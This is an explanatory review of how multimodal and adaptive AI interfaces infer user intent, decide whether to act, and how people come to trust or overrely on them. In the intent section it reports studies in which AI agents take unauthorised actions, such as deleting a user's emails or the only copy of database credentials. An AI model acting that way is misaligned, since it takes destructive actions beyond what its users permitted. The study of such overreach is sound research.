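# Multimodal and adaptive AI interfaces: how they infer what people want, and the risks of trusting them too much

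## What multimodal and adaptive interfaces are

A multimodal interface lets a person communicate with a machine through two or more channels, such as speech, gaze, gesture, touch or text, and often combines them to work out what the person means. An adaptive interface changes its behaviour based on what it learns about the user or the situation. Many recent AI products are both. Voice assistants, smart glasses and some robots infer what someone wants from several kinds of signal and adjust to that person over time.

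A person wearing smart glasses might look at an electric heater across the room and say "turn that off". According to Free Press Journal (2026), a camera and microphones in Samsung's display-free glasses pick up what the wearer sees and hears, Google's Gemini assistant processes it on a connected phone, and speakers in the frame play the answer.

Before switching anything off, the system has to establish that the wearer was talking to it and not to someone else in the room. It then has to turn the sound into words, which don't mention a heater. The meaning of "that" depends on where the wearer is looking, but a forward-facing camera shows only roughly where the head points, which isn't always where the eyes are looking. If a lamp stands next to the heater, both appear in the middle of the picture. Even if the software picks the heater, it still has to match it to an entry in the home's list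 of connected devices, which may include a "heater 1" and a "heater 2". "Off" is also ambiguous. The wearer may be too warm, or may only want the fan noise to stop because the phone is ringing, in which case they would be annoyed to find the room cold an hour later. Finally, the system has to either act or ask, and the right choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

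### Modalities

A modality is one channel of communication between a person and a machine, in either direction. The glasses take in speech and pictures and give back sound. Modalities can differ in the information they carry as well as in the sense they use. Speech and text count as two modalities even when the words are the same, because speech carries tone and timing that typing loses.

"Multimodal" interfaces can work in quite different ways. A phone that lets its owner either type or dictate a message has two modalities, but each is enough on its own, so the software never has to combine them. The heater request requires the software to combine speech with a picture, because the spoken instruction doesn't identify the object and the picture only shows what is in the room. Engineers call this combining step fusion.

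An interface can be adaptive without being multimodal, and vice versa. For example, a spam filter that learns from what its owner deletes is adaptive but works through a single channel.

### Adaptive and adaptable

Researchers also distinguish adaptive interfaces from adaptable ones. *AnAmeter* (2009), a paper on measuring adaptation, uses "adaptive" when the system initiates the change and "adaptable" when the user requests it. For example, glasses are adaptive if they lower their own volume when the wearer walks into a library, and adaptable if the wearer turns the volume down in a settings menu.

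Researchers have long run experiments on the choice between them, often using menus. *Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Findlater and McGrenere compared menus that stayed fixed, menus that rearranged themselves and menus that users could rearrange. Most people preferred the menus they could rearrange, and they worked faster with them than with the self-rearranging ones. Gajos and colleagues found that the benefit of a self-adjusting menu depended largely on how accurate and predictable its adjustments were. Even a menu that usually predicts correctly can slow people down, because they stop knowing where things are. *Multimodal Systems* (2020), a survey of the wider field, also notes cases where a static interface beat an adaptive one, though it holds that adaptation can bring undeniable benefits.

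Users mostly don't make changes themselves, which weakens the apparent case for leaving changes to them. An earlier experiment by Belo and colleagues used mixed reality headsets, which place digital panels in the wearer's view of a real room. Participants chose where the panels should sit at the start and revised that choice in only 6 of 57 cases. The menu results may also carry over poorly to a headset or a pair of glasses. Findlater and McGrenere themselves found that adaptation becomes more valuable as items get harder to reach, and a settings menu is hard to reach for someone with wet hands at a chopping board.

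Elahimanesh and colleagues tested an interface in which the user and the software share control of where panels go. For example, a cook walking to the fridge can tell the recipe panel to follow, and the software works out where to put it and keeps it there as the cook moves. In the experiment, 24 participants used speech control, hand control and the two together during tasks that required moving about, either searching for hidden objects or cooking. They rated the combination highest, and more than half never opened the graphical menu when they had both speech and hand control.

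The paper calls this user-led adaptation. It is adaptable because the user starts the change, but the earlier accuracy problem returns because the software has to infer what "follow me" means. Participants often refined or replaced a command once they saw what it did.

### Explicit and implicit input

Explicit input is a command that a person types, says or taps. In *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context*, Schmidt contrasts this with implicit input, an action that a person does not primarily aim at a computer but that the computer takes as input anyway. One of his examples is a rubbish bin that scans the barcodes of discarded packaging and adds the products to a suggested shopping list. The bin treats throwing away a can as a sign that the person may want another, which is wrong if they disliked the first one.

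Schmidt also counted context as implicit input, meaning a person's circumstances, such as the time, the place, the noise and light, who else is there, and the task at hand. He described a necktie with two microphones and a motion sensor that could detect whether its wearer was speaking and whether they were standing still, walking or running. A phone could use that information to determine whether to interrupt.

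Actions are hard to sort into explicit and implicit ones because one action can be both. Serim and Jacucci (2019), in *Explicating "Implicit Interaction"*, argue that "implicit" describes the link between an input and a particular effect. Someone who triggers the lights by walking into a smart room has given implicit input, unless they walked in to turn the lights on. Bookmarking a web page is explicit input for saving the page, but implicit input if a search engine also uses the bookmark to guess at the person's interests.

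The look at the heater shows why this matters. People tend to look at what they are talking about without meaning anything by it. But a wearer who has learned how the glasses work may deliberately turn their head towards the heater and hold it there as part of the command. The camera records much the same picture either way. Pauses are also hard to interpret. OpenAI concedes in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that its earlier turn-based voice models relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so they could interrupt a person who stopped briefly to think.

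People may not know that a machine is using their behaviour. Dix wrote about "incidental" interaction, in which a system interprets an action meant for one purpose as serving another. As Serim and Jacucci explain his scheme, a person may expect the lights to come on when they enter a room without having entered for that reason, whereas an incidental effect is one they neither intended nor expected. Someone who expects the lights will notice when they fail, but a person who doesn't know that a machine is tracking their glances will find it much harder to notice when it misreads one.

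### From Put-That-There to general models

Combining speech with pointing is an old idea. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at MIT in which the user sat facing a wall-sized screen, wearing a magnetic position sensor on one wrist. The speech recogniser could hold up to 120 words and accept sentences of up to five words. The user could create, move, change and delete coloured shapes with spoken commands. To move a shape, the user could either describe it and its destination aloud or point while saying "put that there".

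The program followed a simple rule that a programmer had written by hand. A small cursor on the screen tracked the user's pointing hand. When the user said "that", the program selected whatever lay under the cursor. When the user said "there", it used the cursor's position as the destination. If the user hesitated before "there", the program waited, because the command still lacked a destination.

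Bolt's problem was easier than the one with the heater for two reasons. The program had drawn every shape itself, so it already had a record of what was on the screen and where. A shape also lost some of its colour as soon as the program selected it, so the user could see whether it was the right one. In *Put-that-there*, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate, and used spoken questions to clear up ambiguous input.

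The assistants that became common in households in the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, relied mainly on speech, without pointing. Their developers listed the tasks each assistant would support and the details each task required, such as a duration for a timer or a name for a call. This worked well for timers and music. Requests outside the list usually got an apology or a web search, and "turn that off" was hard to interpret unless an earlier sentence had named the device.

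Large multimodal models, which are neural networks trained on text together with images, sound or video, changed the method. In a common design, one component converts a picture into lists of numbers in the same format that the model uses for pieces of words. The model then computes its output from the picture and sentence together, as a single sequence. It learns from its training data to connect "that" with the middle of the picture, so nobody has to write a rule for it. It can therefore handle objects and phrasings that no developer planned for, but when it picks the lamp by mistake, developers have no single rule to look up and correct.

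Some hand-built parts remain. In Elahimanesh and colleagues' mixed-reality system, a language model translates the spoken request into goals and constraints, and conventional optimisation software then positions the panels. Newer products also don't always support more modalities than older ones. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that Google's Gemini Live offers continuous conversation with camera and screen sharing. OpenAI's GPT‑Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, launched in July 2026 without video, so users who wanted to show it something had to go back to an older voice mode.

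An AI agent is a system, usually built around a model of this kind, that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, without needing an instruction for each step, though people use the term loosely. OpenAI's "dots" are a current example. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), they are always on, flag changes in connected email and calendars without a prompt, and browse the web on their own cloud computers, but the user confirms every payment. An agent that misreads a request may take several more steps based on that mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give a useless answer.

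### How many people use them

In July 2026 OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT features such as Voice and Dictation. In *OpenAI*, a November interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, Kantrowitz gives a newer figure of 250 million a week, or about one in five of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Both figures include dictation, which only turns speech into text, so fewer people than this talk with the model.

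AI glasses are a far smaller business. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) counts 4.2 million shipped in the first half of 2026, up 127% from a year earlier. Meta shipped 3.4 million, an 81.3% share. The second-largest vendor, Even Realities, shipped 102,000, and its glasses have no camera.

Other analysts give different numbers, but Meta dominates in all of them. FutureFive's *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that shipments rose 263% and that Meta holds 94% of the market for glasses without a display. For the broader category of smart glasses, Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker H1 2026 Update* puts growth at 212% and Meta's share at about 84%. Some of the disagreement is probably because firms define the category differently, and small changes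 in a low starting number can greatly change the growth rate.

The pace since then is less certain. IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026), published in June, forecast shipments of 13.6 million display-less glasses for the full year. To reach that, second-half shipments would have to be more than twice Omdia's count for the first half. But growth in smart-glasses sales at EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, fell from nearly 100% in the second quarter to 20% in the third, according to Smirnova's *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées*. New glasses from Google's partners may help, though the forecast looks hard to reach.

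According to Counterpoint, 96% of the AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 have no display. Bolt's user saw the selected shape fade, but someone wearing these glasses has only a spoken reply and whatever they notice happening in the room. Suppose the person with the heater is wearing them, and the software matches the heater in view to "heater 2", which is in the bedroom, switches that one off and replies "done". If the wearer is already on the way out of the house and doesn't look back, the heater they meant stays on. So we need to ask how well these systems infer what a person wants, and what happens when people assume they have inferred it correctly.

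## Intent: how a system infers it and decides whether to act

A person's intent is what they want done in this interaction. It's easy to confuse with the literal meaning of their words, their longer-term goals, and what they have allowed the system to do. When the wearer of the glasses looks at the heater and says "turn that off", the literal meaning is only that some device should be turned off, while the intent is to turn off this heater. The longer-term goal may be a smaller electricity bill. The wearer has given the system permission only to turn off this heater now. Lowering the thermostat in every room would also cut the bill, but the wearer didn't ask for that and might be angry if the system did it.

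*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) proposes a test of whether a language model responds to a request's intent rather than its wording. A model passes if it gives the same distribution of answers to every phrasing of one request, and a different distribution when the underlying request changes. The paper acknowledges that this standard may be too strict. The test is also easier to apply to typed questions about the capital of France than to the glasses, where the same three words mean different things in different rooms.

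### Hard cases

A sarcastic speaker's intent differs from the literal meaning of the words. If someone comes home to a freezing house and says "lovely, thanks for the heating", software that stores this as praise will leave the house cold again tomorrow. Tone of voice should help, but *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that current models often misread it. The team gave two of Alibaba's Qwen models clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. When the newer model received the audio as well as the transcript, it missed fewer sarcastic lines but wrongly flagged more sincere ones. These false alarms clustered on lines with raised pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic lines in the English clips tended to have lower pitch. When the team altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips, the models labelled up to 60% of them sarcastic.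 Earlier work cited in the paper found nearly the reverse problem in emotion recognition, where models followed the words when voice and words conflicted. Models may therefore give tone too little weight in one task and too much in another.

People also change their minds halfway through a sentence, so their intent at the start of a request may be out of date by the end. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a flight to New York, hesitates, and changes it to Boston. The study tested six voice systems on 100 recordings of real speakers, 21 of which included a correction like this. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, completed 59% of the tasks with corrections. A conventional system, which transcribes the speech and then passes the transcript to a language model, completed 18%. With so few recordings, the ranking of the systems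 in between means little, and newer voice models have since come out.

Some systems add to the difficulty by starting work before the speaker has finished. xAI's Grok called a tool early in 42% of cases and GPT-Realtime in 11%. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes producing a call to an outside service from sending it. Software can save time by preparing the New York search early and throw the result away if it isn't needed, but it can't do that with a ticket it has already booked.

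A person may glance at a device without wanting it to do anything. A wearer who looks at the thermostat while wondering whether to put on a jumper hasn't asked for anything, so the software's possible interpretations must include "no request".

An agent can correctly infer what a user wants and still do something she hasn't authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns suggestions, but it has already deleted several of the emails. They were only promotions, so she lost nothing important. The team built 286 tasks in which an agent could overstep in this way and ran them on four models within three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs. Longer reasoning made almost no difference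 (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

The tasks are probably much harder than average, because the team based them on 44 documented cases of overstepping and added pressures that push an agent towards doing it again. The result therefore doesn't mean that agents overstep on a fifth of everyday requests. The more telling result is that overstepping had little to do with competence. An unauthorised action still occurred in 19.1% of the runs in which the agent completed its task, so a test that only checks whether the job got done would miss the problem.

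Agents may overstep more often when users don't spell out the limits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, a user casually asks a coding agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files and the only copy of a set of database credentials. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the credentials. Across paired scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped 17.1% of the time when the researchers removed that statement. People rarely write such statements, so the second figure is closer to normal use.

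Asking the user before acting seems to reduce overstepping, though the evidence is mixed. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for more permissive products. Zhang and colleagues also ran OpenHands and found hardly any difference between frameworks (18.1% to 19.7%), so the benefit of asking may depend on the settings or the kind of task. In their data, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the others. This is a correlation, and agents may ask more often when the limit is obvious.

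An agent can also overstep just by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) includes the example of an agent that reads someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. The person wants help with the budget but hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent see their bank records.

### From signals to a probability

A system can't observe intent directly and has to estimate it from signals such as words, gaze and gestures. Bayes' rule gives the standard way to do this:

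P(goal | signals, context) ∝ P(signals | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

The last term, the prior, is how likely each goal is before the system considers the person's signals. It depends on context, such as the time of day and what this person usually asks for. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable these signals would be if the person had that goal. The system multiplies the two for each candidate goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system then divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the probabilities add up to 1.

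Suppose "that" could mean a lamp or a heater. It's evening, and the wearer switches the lamp off most evenings, so the priors are 0.6 for the lamp and 0.4 for the heater. The glasses then detect the wearer looking towards the heater. People who mean the heater look that way 80% of the time, and people who mean the lamp do so 30% of the time, perhaps because the two stand close together. The wearer also points in roughly the same direction, which has a likelihood of 0.7 if they mean the heater and 0.2 if they mean the lamp. All these numbers are invented.

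| Step | Lamp | Heater |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of the gaze | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Probability after gaze | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Likelihood of the pointing | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Previous probability × likelihood | 0.072 | 0.448 |
| Probability after gaze and pointing | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The gaze is enough to overturn the prior, and the pointing takes the heater to about 0.86.

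However, 0.86 is probably too high. The calculation assumes that gaze and pointing are independent once we fix which device the wearer means. In practice, the two tend to occur together. Bashar, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2026) note in *Eyes on Many* that people instinctively look towards objects of interest when they point and select. The two measurements can also share errors. If the glasses sit slightly crooked and use one camera to estimate both directions, both estimates will lean towards the heater even when the wearer means the lamp.

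To correct for this, the system needs the likelihood of the pointing given both the goal and the gaze. Suppose that, among people who seem to look towards the heater, 80% of those who mean the heater and 60% of those who mean the lamp also seem to point at the heater. These figures are compatible with the overall ones of 0.7 and 0.2. Multiplying them by the probabilities from gaze alone gives 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512 for the heater and 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216 for the lamp, which puts the heater at about 0.70. If the hand always followed the eyes exactly, the pointing would add no information and the heater would stay at 0.64.

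Another reason to distrust the 0.86 is that the list has only two entries, and the final step always makes their probabilities add up to 1. If the wearer meant the radio, or was talking to someone else in the room, the calculation would still split all the probability between the lamp and the heater.

### Combining channels

Fusion, the step that combines evidence from several channels, can happen early or late. In late fusion, each channel has its own recogniser, which produces a list of possible interpretations, and the software then combines the lists, as in the heater calculation. In early fusion, the software combines the signals themselves before any recogniser has interpreted them. This suits signals that are tightly linked in time, such as speech and lip movements, where the shape of the mouth can help to identify a sound that noise has blurred. Late fusion is easier to build and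 repair, because engineers can test and replace each recogniser separately, but a recogniser may discard a detail that would have mattered in combination with another channel.

Combining two unreliable recognisers can make a system more reliable than using one, because each channel helps to correct recognition errors in the other. Oviatt showed this effect, called mutual disambiguation, in *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture*. The study used over 2,000 commands that native and accented speakers of English gave to QuickSet, a system on a handheld computer that let people control a map by speaking and drawing with a pen.

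*Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, her later overview, gives the example of a user who said "zoom out" and drew a checkmark. The speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" only fourth, so speech recognition alone would have led to the wrong command. But the three phrases ranked above it made sense only with a circle or a question mark, and neither was on the gesture recogniser's list. QuickSet ruled out those three combinations, which left "zoom out" at the top.

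In this experiment, the system interpreted one in eight commands correctly because of mutual disambiguation, and the speech error rate was 41% lower than with speech processing alone. The eight accented speakers benefited more than the eight native speakers. Speech recognition was 9.5 percentage points worse for the accented speakers, but the two groups no longer differed significantly once the system also used pen input. In a second experiment, 22 native speakers gave half their commands in a quiet room and half while walking through a cafeteria. Mutual disambiguation accounted for one in seven correct results, and total errors fell by 19% to 35%, depending on the microphone.

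Speech recognition has improved enormously since then, so a pen would correct far fewer commands today. The pen helped because the speech and gesture recognisers tended to make different mistakes, and noise and accents hardly affected the pen. That explanation still applies, and it is the independence condition from the heater example. Two channels that fail for the same reason, like gaze and pointing from a crooked camera, can't correct each other this way.

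End-to-end models, which process all the channels in one network, have mostly eliminated the separate lists. They work more like early fusion, but they lack QuickSet's rules about which combinations are possible, so they may not reject an impossible one. Adding a channel can therefore make the results worse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, gave one model transcripts alone and then transcripts with audio. On English sitcom clips, the audio corrected 24 errors and introduced 13. On Chinese stand-up, it corrected 34 and introduced 43, all of them sincere lines that the model now labelled sarcastic.

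Pointing is a closer match for the heater. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, tested models on first-person pictures, some simulated and some taken by eight volunteers wearing smart glasses in shops, flats and zoos. Each picture showed a hand pointing at something and came with a question such as "how do I use this?" People got 96% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got 63%, and random guessing would have got 30%. The models often picked whatever was close to the hand or stood out in the picture, instead of following the line of the finger.

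Gemini 3 is no longer Google's newest model, and the gap may have narrowed. The gap also seems fixable, since extra training on the simulated pictures raised one small open model's score from 58% to 78%. This suggests that models had been trained on too few examples of pointing from the wearer's point of view.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Once a system has a probability for each goal, it still has to choose what to do. The most influential rule for this comes from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut ran alongside Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something after opening an email. It used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the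 calendar and filled in an appointment.

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user. Say that p is the probability that the system has the right goal. If a right action is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 40, then the expected value of acting is 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40. Suppose that asking is worth 6 whatever the answer, since it gets the right result in the end but takes up the person's time. Then acting beats asking only when 50p − 40 is more than 6, which means that p has to be above 0.92. If a wrong action costs only 5, the expected value of acting is 15p − 5, and the system should act when p is above about 0.73. (These figures are made up too. Horvitz put his values on a scale from 0 to 1.)

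So the same evidence can justify different choices. At 0.86, the glasses should switch off an ordinary living-room heater without asking, because the wearer can easily switch it back on if they meant the lamp. If the heater keeps the pipes from freezing, a mistake is much more serious, and the glasses should ask. Counting the same evidence twice would also lead the glasses to act when they shouldn't, because at the corrected figure of 0.70 they should ask even about the ordinary heater.

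In this example, asking is always better than doing nothing because the wearer certainly wants something switched off. LookOut often lacked that certainty, since someone reading an email might not want help. Horvitz therefore gave asking two values, one for when the user has the goal and another for when they don't. Suppose the glasses could offer, unprompted, to switch off the heater, and p is the probability that the wearer wants this. If asking has a value of 6 when the wearer wants it and −2 when they don't, and staying silent has a value of 0, then the expected value of asking is 6p − 2(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so below that the glasses should stay silent.

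The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz says an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should need more certainty before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut let users set the values of these outcomes or choose the two thresholds directly.

A system can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't identify which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to pick the day. This is often better than asking a question, because the user gets something useful straight away and can easily correct a slightly wrong guess. Doing part of the job works less well for a heater, which is either on or off.

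The rule is harder to apply to an end-to-end model than to LookOut. LookOut's classifier produced a probability for the one goal it was built to detect, and the program compared this with the thresholds. A multimodal model may go straight from the picture and the sentence to a command for "heater 1" without producing a probability that the user meant the heater. Developers can roughly estimate one by running the same request several times and counting how often the model picks the heater, but this is slow, and a model can make the same mistake every time. The values are also a problem, because a general assistant may have to handle thousands of kinds of action, and nobody has written down how bad a mistake would be for each.

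### The Midas touch

Some interfaces let people select things by looking at them. They usually use dwell selection, in which the software treats a look that lasts for, say, half a second as a click. But reading a label can take longer than that, so the software can select something a person only meant to read. Researchers have called this the Midas touch problem since 1990, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food. In the terms of the previous section, a dwell selector has a very low threshold for acting and no option to ask.

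*The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (Dastgheib and Pourmahdian, 2026) compared selecting targets by gaze with selecting them by hand pointing. The analysis covers 69 people, who each selected highlighted targets arranged in a circle on a screen. Everyone used both methods, with and without time pressure, and with the interface either fixed or adapting when performance dropped, for a total of eight blocks of 27 trials per person. Participants clicked on the target in the hand condition and had to hold the cursor on it for 500 milliseconds in the gaze condition.

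| Measure | Hand | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Time to select | 1.09 s | 1.19 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 38.9 | 46.4 |

The gaze and hand conditions produced mostly different kinds of error. In the gaze condition, 99.2% of errors were slips, where the software selected something the participant hadn't meant to select. In the hand condition, 95.7% were misses, where the participant tried to click the target but failed to hit it. The adaptive gaze interface hid unimportant parts of the screen when someone was struggling. This lowered the error rate only from 19.1% to 18.2% and did nothing about slips, presumably because a tidier screen doesn't help the software tell looking from choosing. The adaptive hand interface, which should have enlarged the targets, never ran because of a bug.

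The study simulated gaze instead of measuring it. Participants worked on their own computers without an eye tracker or a headset. The "hand" was an ordinary mouse pointer, and the "gaze" was also a pointer, which the software made to lag, jitter and freeze as real eye-tracking signals do. The paper defends this as more controlled than using real eye trackers, and it shows how badly dwell selection copes with a noisy pointer. But the Midas touch happens because people's eyes wander over a scene while they take it in, and people don't need to move a mouse around to do that. The split between slips and misses may also come partly from the design, since a system that selects by itself will tend to produce accidental selections and one that waits for a click will not. So the tenfold difference in errors is weak evidence about real glasses or headsets.

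Bashar and colleagues used real gaze, in virtual reality, with 30 participants who had to select six, eight or ten objects from a grid. Participants looked at each object and then confirmed the choice by dwelling on it for 450 milliseconds, pinching their fingers or saying a word such as "select". They performed best overall when they looked and pinched, and used a double pinch of the other hand to start and finish selecting a group. The pinch solves most of the Midas touch problem, because the eyes only indicate the object and the hand gives the command. Still, half of the participants liked dwelling best, and they found it tedious to keep repeating a spoken command. People may accept some accidental selections to save effort, at least when mistakes matter as little as they did in this experiment.

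### When there is no settled intent

A common objection to everything so far is that people often haven't decided what they want, so there is nothing definite for the system to find out. Someone who asks for help with an invitation to their mother's seventieth birthday may have no view on the tone, the length or whether to include a photo. A system can use Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to the possible invitations, but no fact about this person makes one of them correct. *Conversations in Space* (2026) reviews research on how people use language models, and much of it is consistent with this objection. Non-experts struggle to say what they want, and their goals often take shape as they see what the model produces.

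*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), which classifies AI tools for creative work, finds that designers usually assume the user already has the outcome in mind and only needs to express it. It separates three situations that call for different help. A user with no settled target benefits from seeing several candidates. A user with a broad target, such as "something warm but short", benefits from breaking it down into specific choices. If the user knows exactly what they want but has put it badly, the system should correct or confirm its interpretation. "Turn that off", in the heater example, belongs in the last group, so the objection barely applies to it, but it is much more serious for writing, design and planning.

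*DiscoverLLM* (2026) formally models intent as something that forms during the exchange. At each turn, the person has a set of requirements, and they can only ask for what is in it. There is also a set of refinements they haven't thought of but could adopt. If the assistant asks about one of these refinements or shows an example that includes it, the person may add it to their requirements. Otherwise, their intent stays the same.

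This changes how useful it is to ask a question. Horvitz's rule gives asking a high value because the user can supply the answer. Under the *DiscoverLLM* model, "what tone would you like?" might prompt someone to form a preference, but a vague "what would you like?" only elicits what they already knew. Showing a funny draft and a formal one may work better than either question, since people can often recognise what they like before they can describe it.

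The reply answers the objection reasonably well but creates a new difficulty. If people adopt refinements only when the assistant brings them up, the assistant's choice of what to show affects what they end up wanting. Two assistants could lead the same person to quite different invitations, and the person might be happy with either. That's harmless for a birthday party, but it would matter more if someone were choosing a pension or a medical treatment and the assistant's early suggestions left out an option they would have preferred. They could check the result against what they now want, but they wouldn't know about the missing option.

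## Trust, reliance and calibration

After a system has acted on its interpretation of a request, the user can accept the result, check it first, or do the job themselves. People often depend on systems they don't much trust and avoid sources they do trust, so trust alone doesn't explain this choice.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Someone who sees the heater switch off doesn't need to trust the glasses, but someone who has already left the house does.

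Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or letting the system proceed, whatever the person feels about it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

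Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier supplied four terms that researchers still use. "Use" means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would help, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. "Abuse" means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. For example, a firm might replace its order desk with voice agents and leave one employee to supervise forty calls at once. That employee will miss errors, and calling this "misuse" would unfairly blame the employee.

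### When trust and reliance part

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared right and wrong explanations of electrical engineering problems from both people and AI. They considered teaching assistants credible but avoided asking them for help for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's maths and knew that it made things up, but they used it heavily because it was available at 2 a.m. and nobody would judge them. One student admitted to using it "way more than I probably should".

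Eight interviews are enough to show that low trust sometimes goes with high reliance, but too few to show how often. The researchers also relied on students' accounts of their habits and didn't observe them doing coursework. The student who admitted to overuse also said they could check the answers in private, so heavy use didn't necessarily mean accepting wrong answers.

Larger studies suggest that trust and reliance are loosely connected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance tended to follow an AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), with the scores accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found no detectable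 link between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = 0.01). The survey measured each with a single question, which makes a weak link hard to detect. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which is in the expected direction (more trust, less checking) but wasn't statistically significant.

Making people more or less trusting will probably change their behaviour somewhat, but less than designers might hope. Some researchers still try to use this effect. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, the assistant adapts to the user's current level of trust.

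### Overreliance and similar terms

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output or action from an AI system when the person had reason and the means to check it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as behaviour rather than a feeling, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

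Overreliance is easy to confuse with several other terms, including automation bias, the tendency to follow software's suggestions instead of checking for oneself. For example, a pharmacist might use software that recommends doses and warns of dangerous drug combinations. A pharmacist with automation bias may go a week without overrelying on the software if every suggestion happens to be right. One without this bias may still overrely on the software by accepting a bad dose when distracted by a fire alarm.

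Complacency is a failure to monitor. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. A pharmacist dispensing a wrong dose that the software recommended suggests automation bias. If the software fails to warn about a drug combination and the pharmacist misses it because they had stopped looking, that suggests complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

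Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that the word "complacency" blames operators for what may be the fault of poor design. A fairer test compares how often people check with how often they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation by calculating an optimal rate of checking and the penalty for departing from it. Questionnaires are a poor substitute. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures when reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

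Dependence is a longer-term pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for repeatedly substituting a system for one's own judgement and learning, which can happen even if the system is always right. The pharmacist may no longer be able to work out a dose when the computer is down. Delegation is handing over a task, and it's often sensible. It becomes a problem when the system isn't fit for the task or when nobody checks a result that needed checking.

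### The four outcomes and how researchers measure them

A user can accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts it | Correct acceptance | Overreliance, if they had reason and means to check |
| User rejects it | Underreliance | Correct rejection |

Most experiments leave out the condition about reason and means, and count every error a user accepts as overreliance. This is convenient because researchers only need to know what the user did and what the right answer was.

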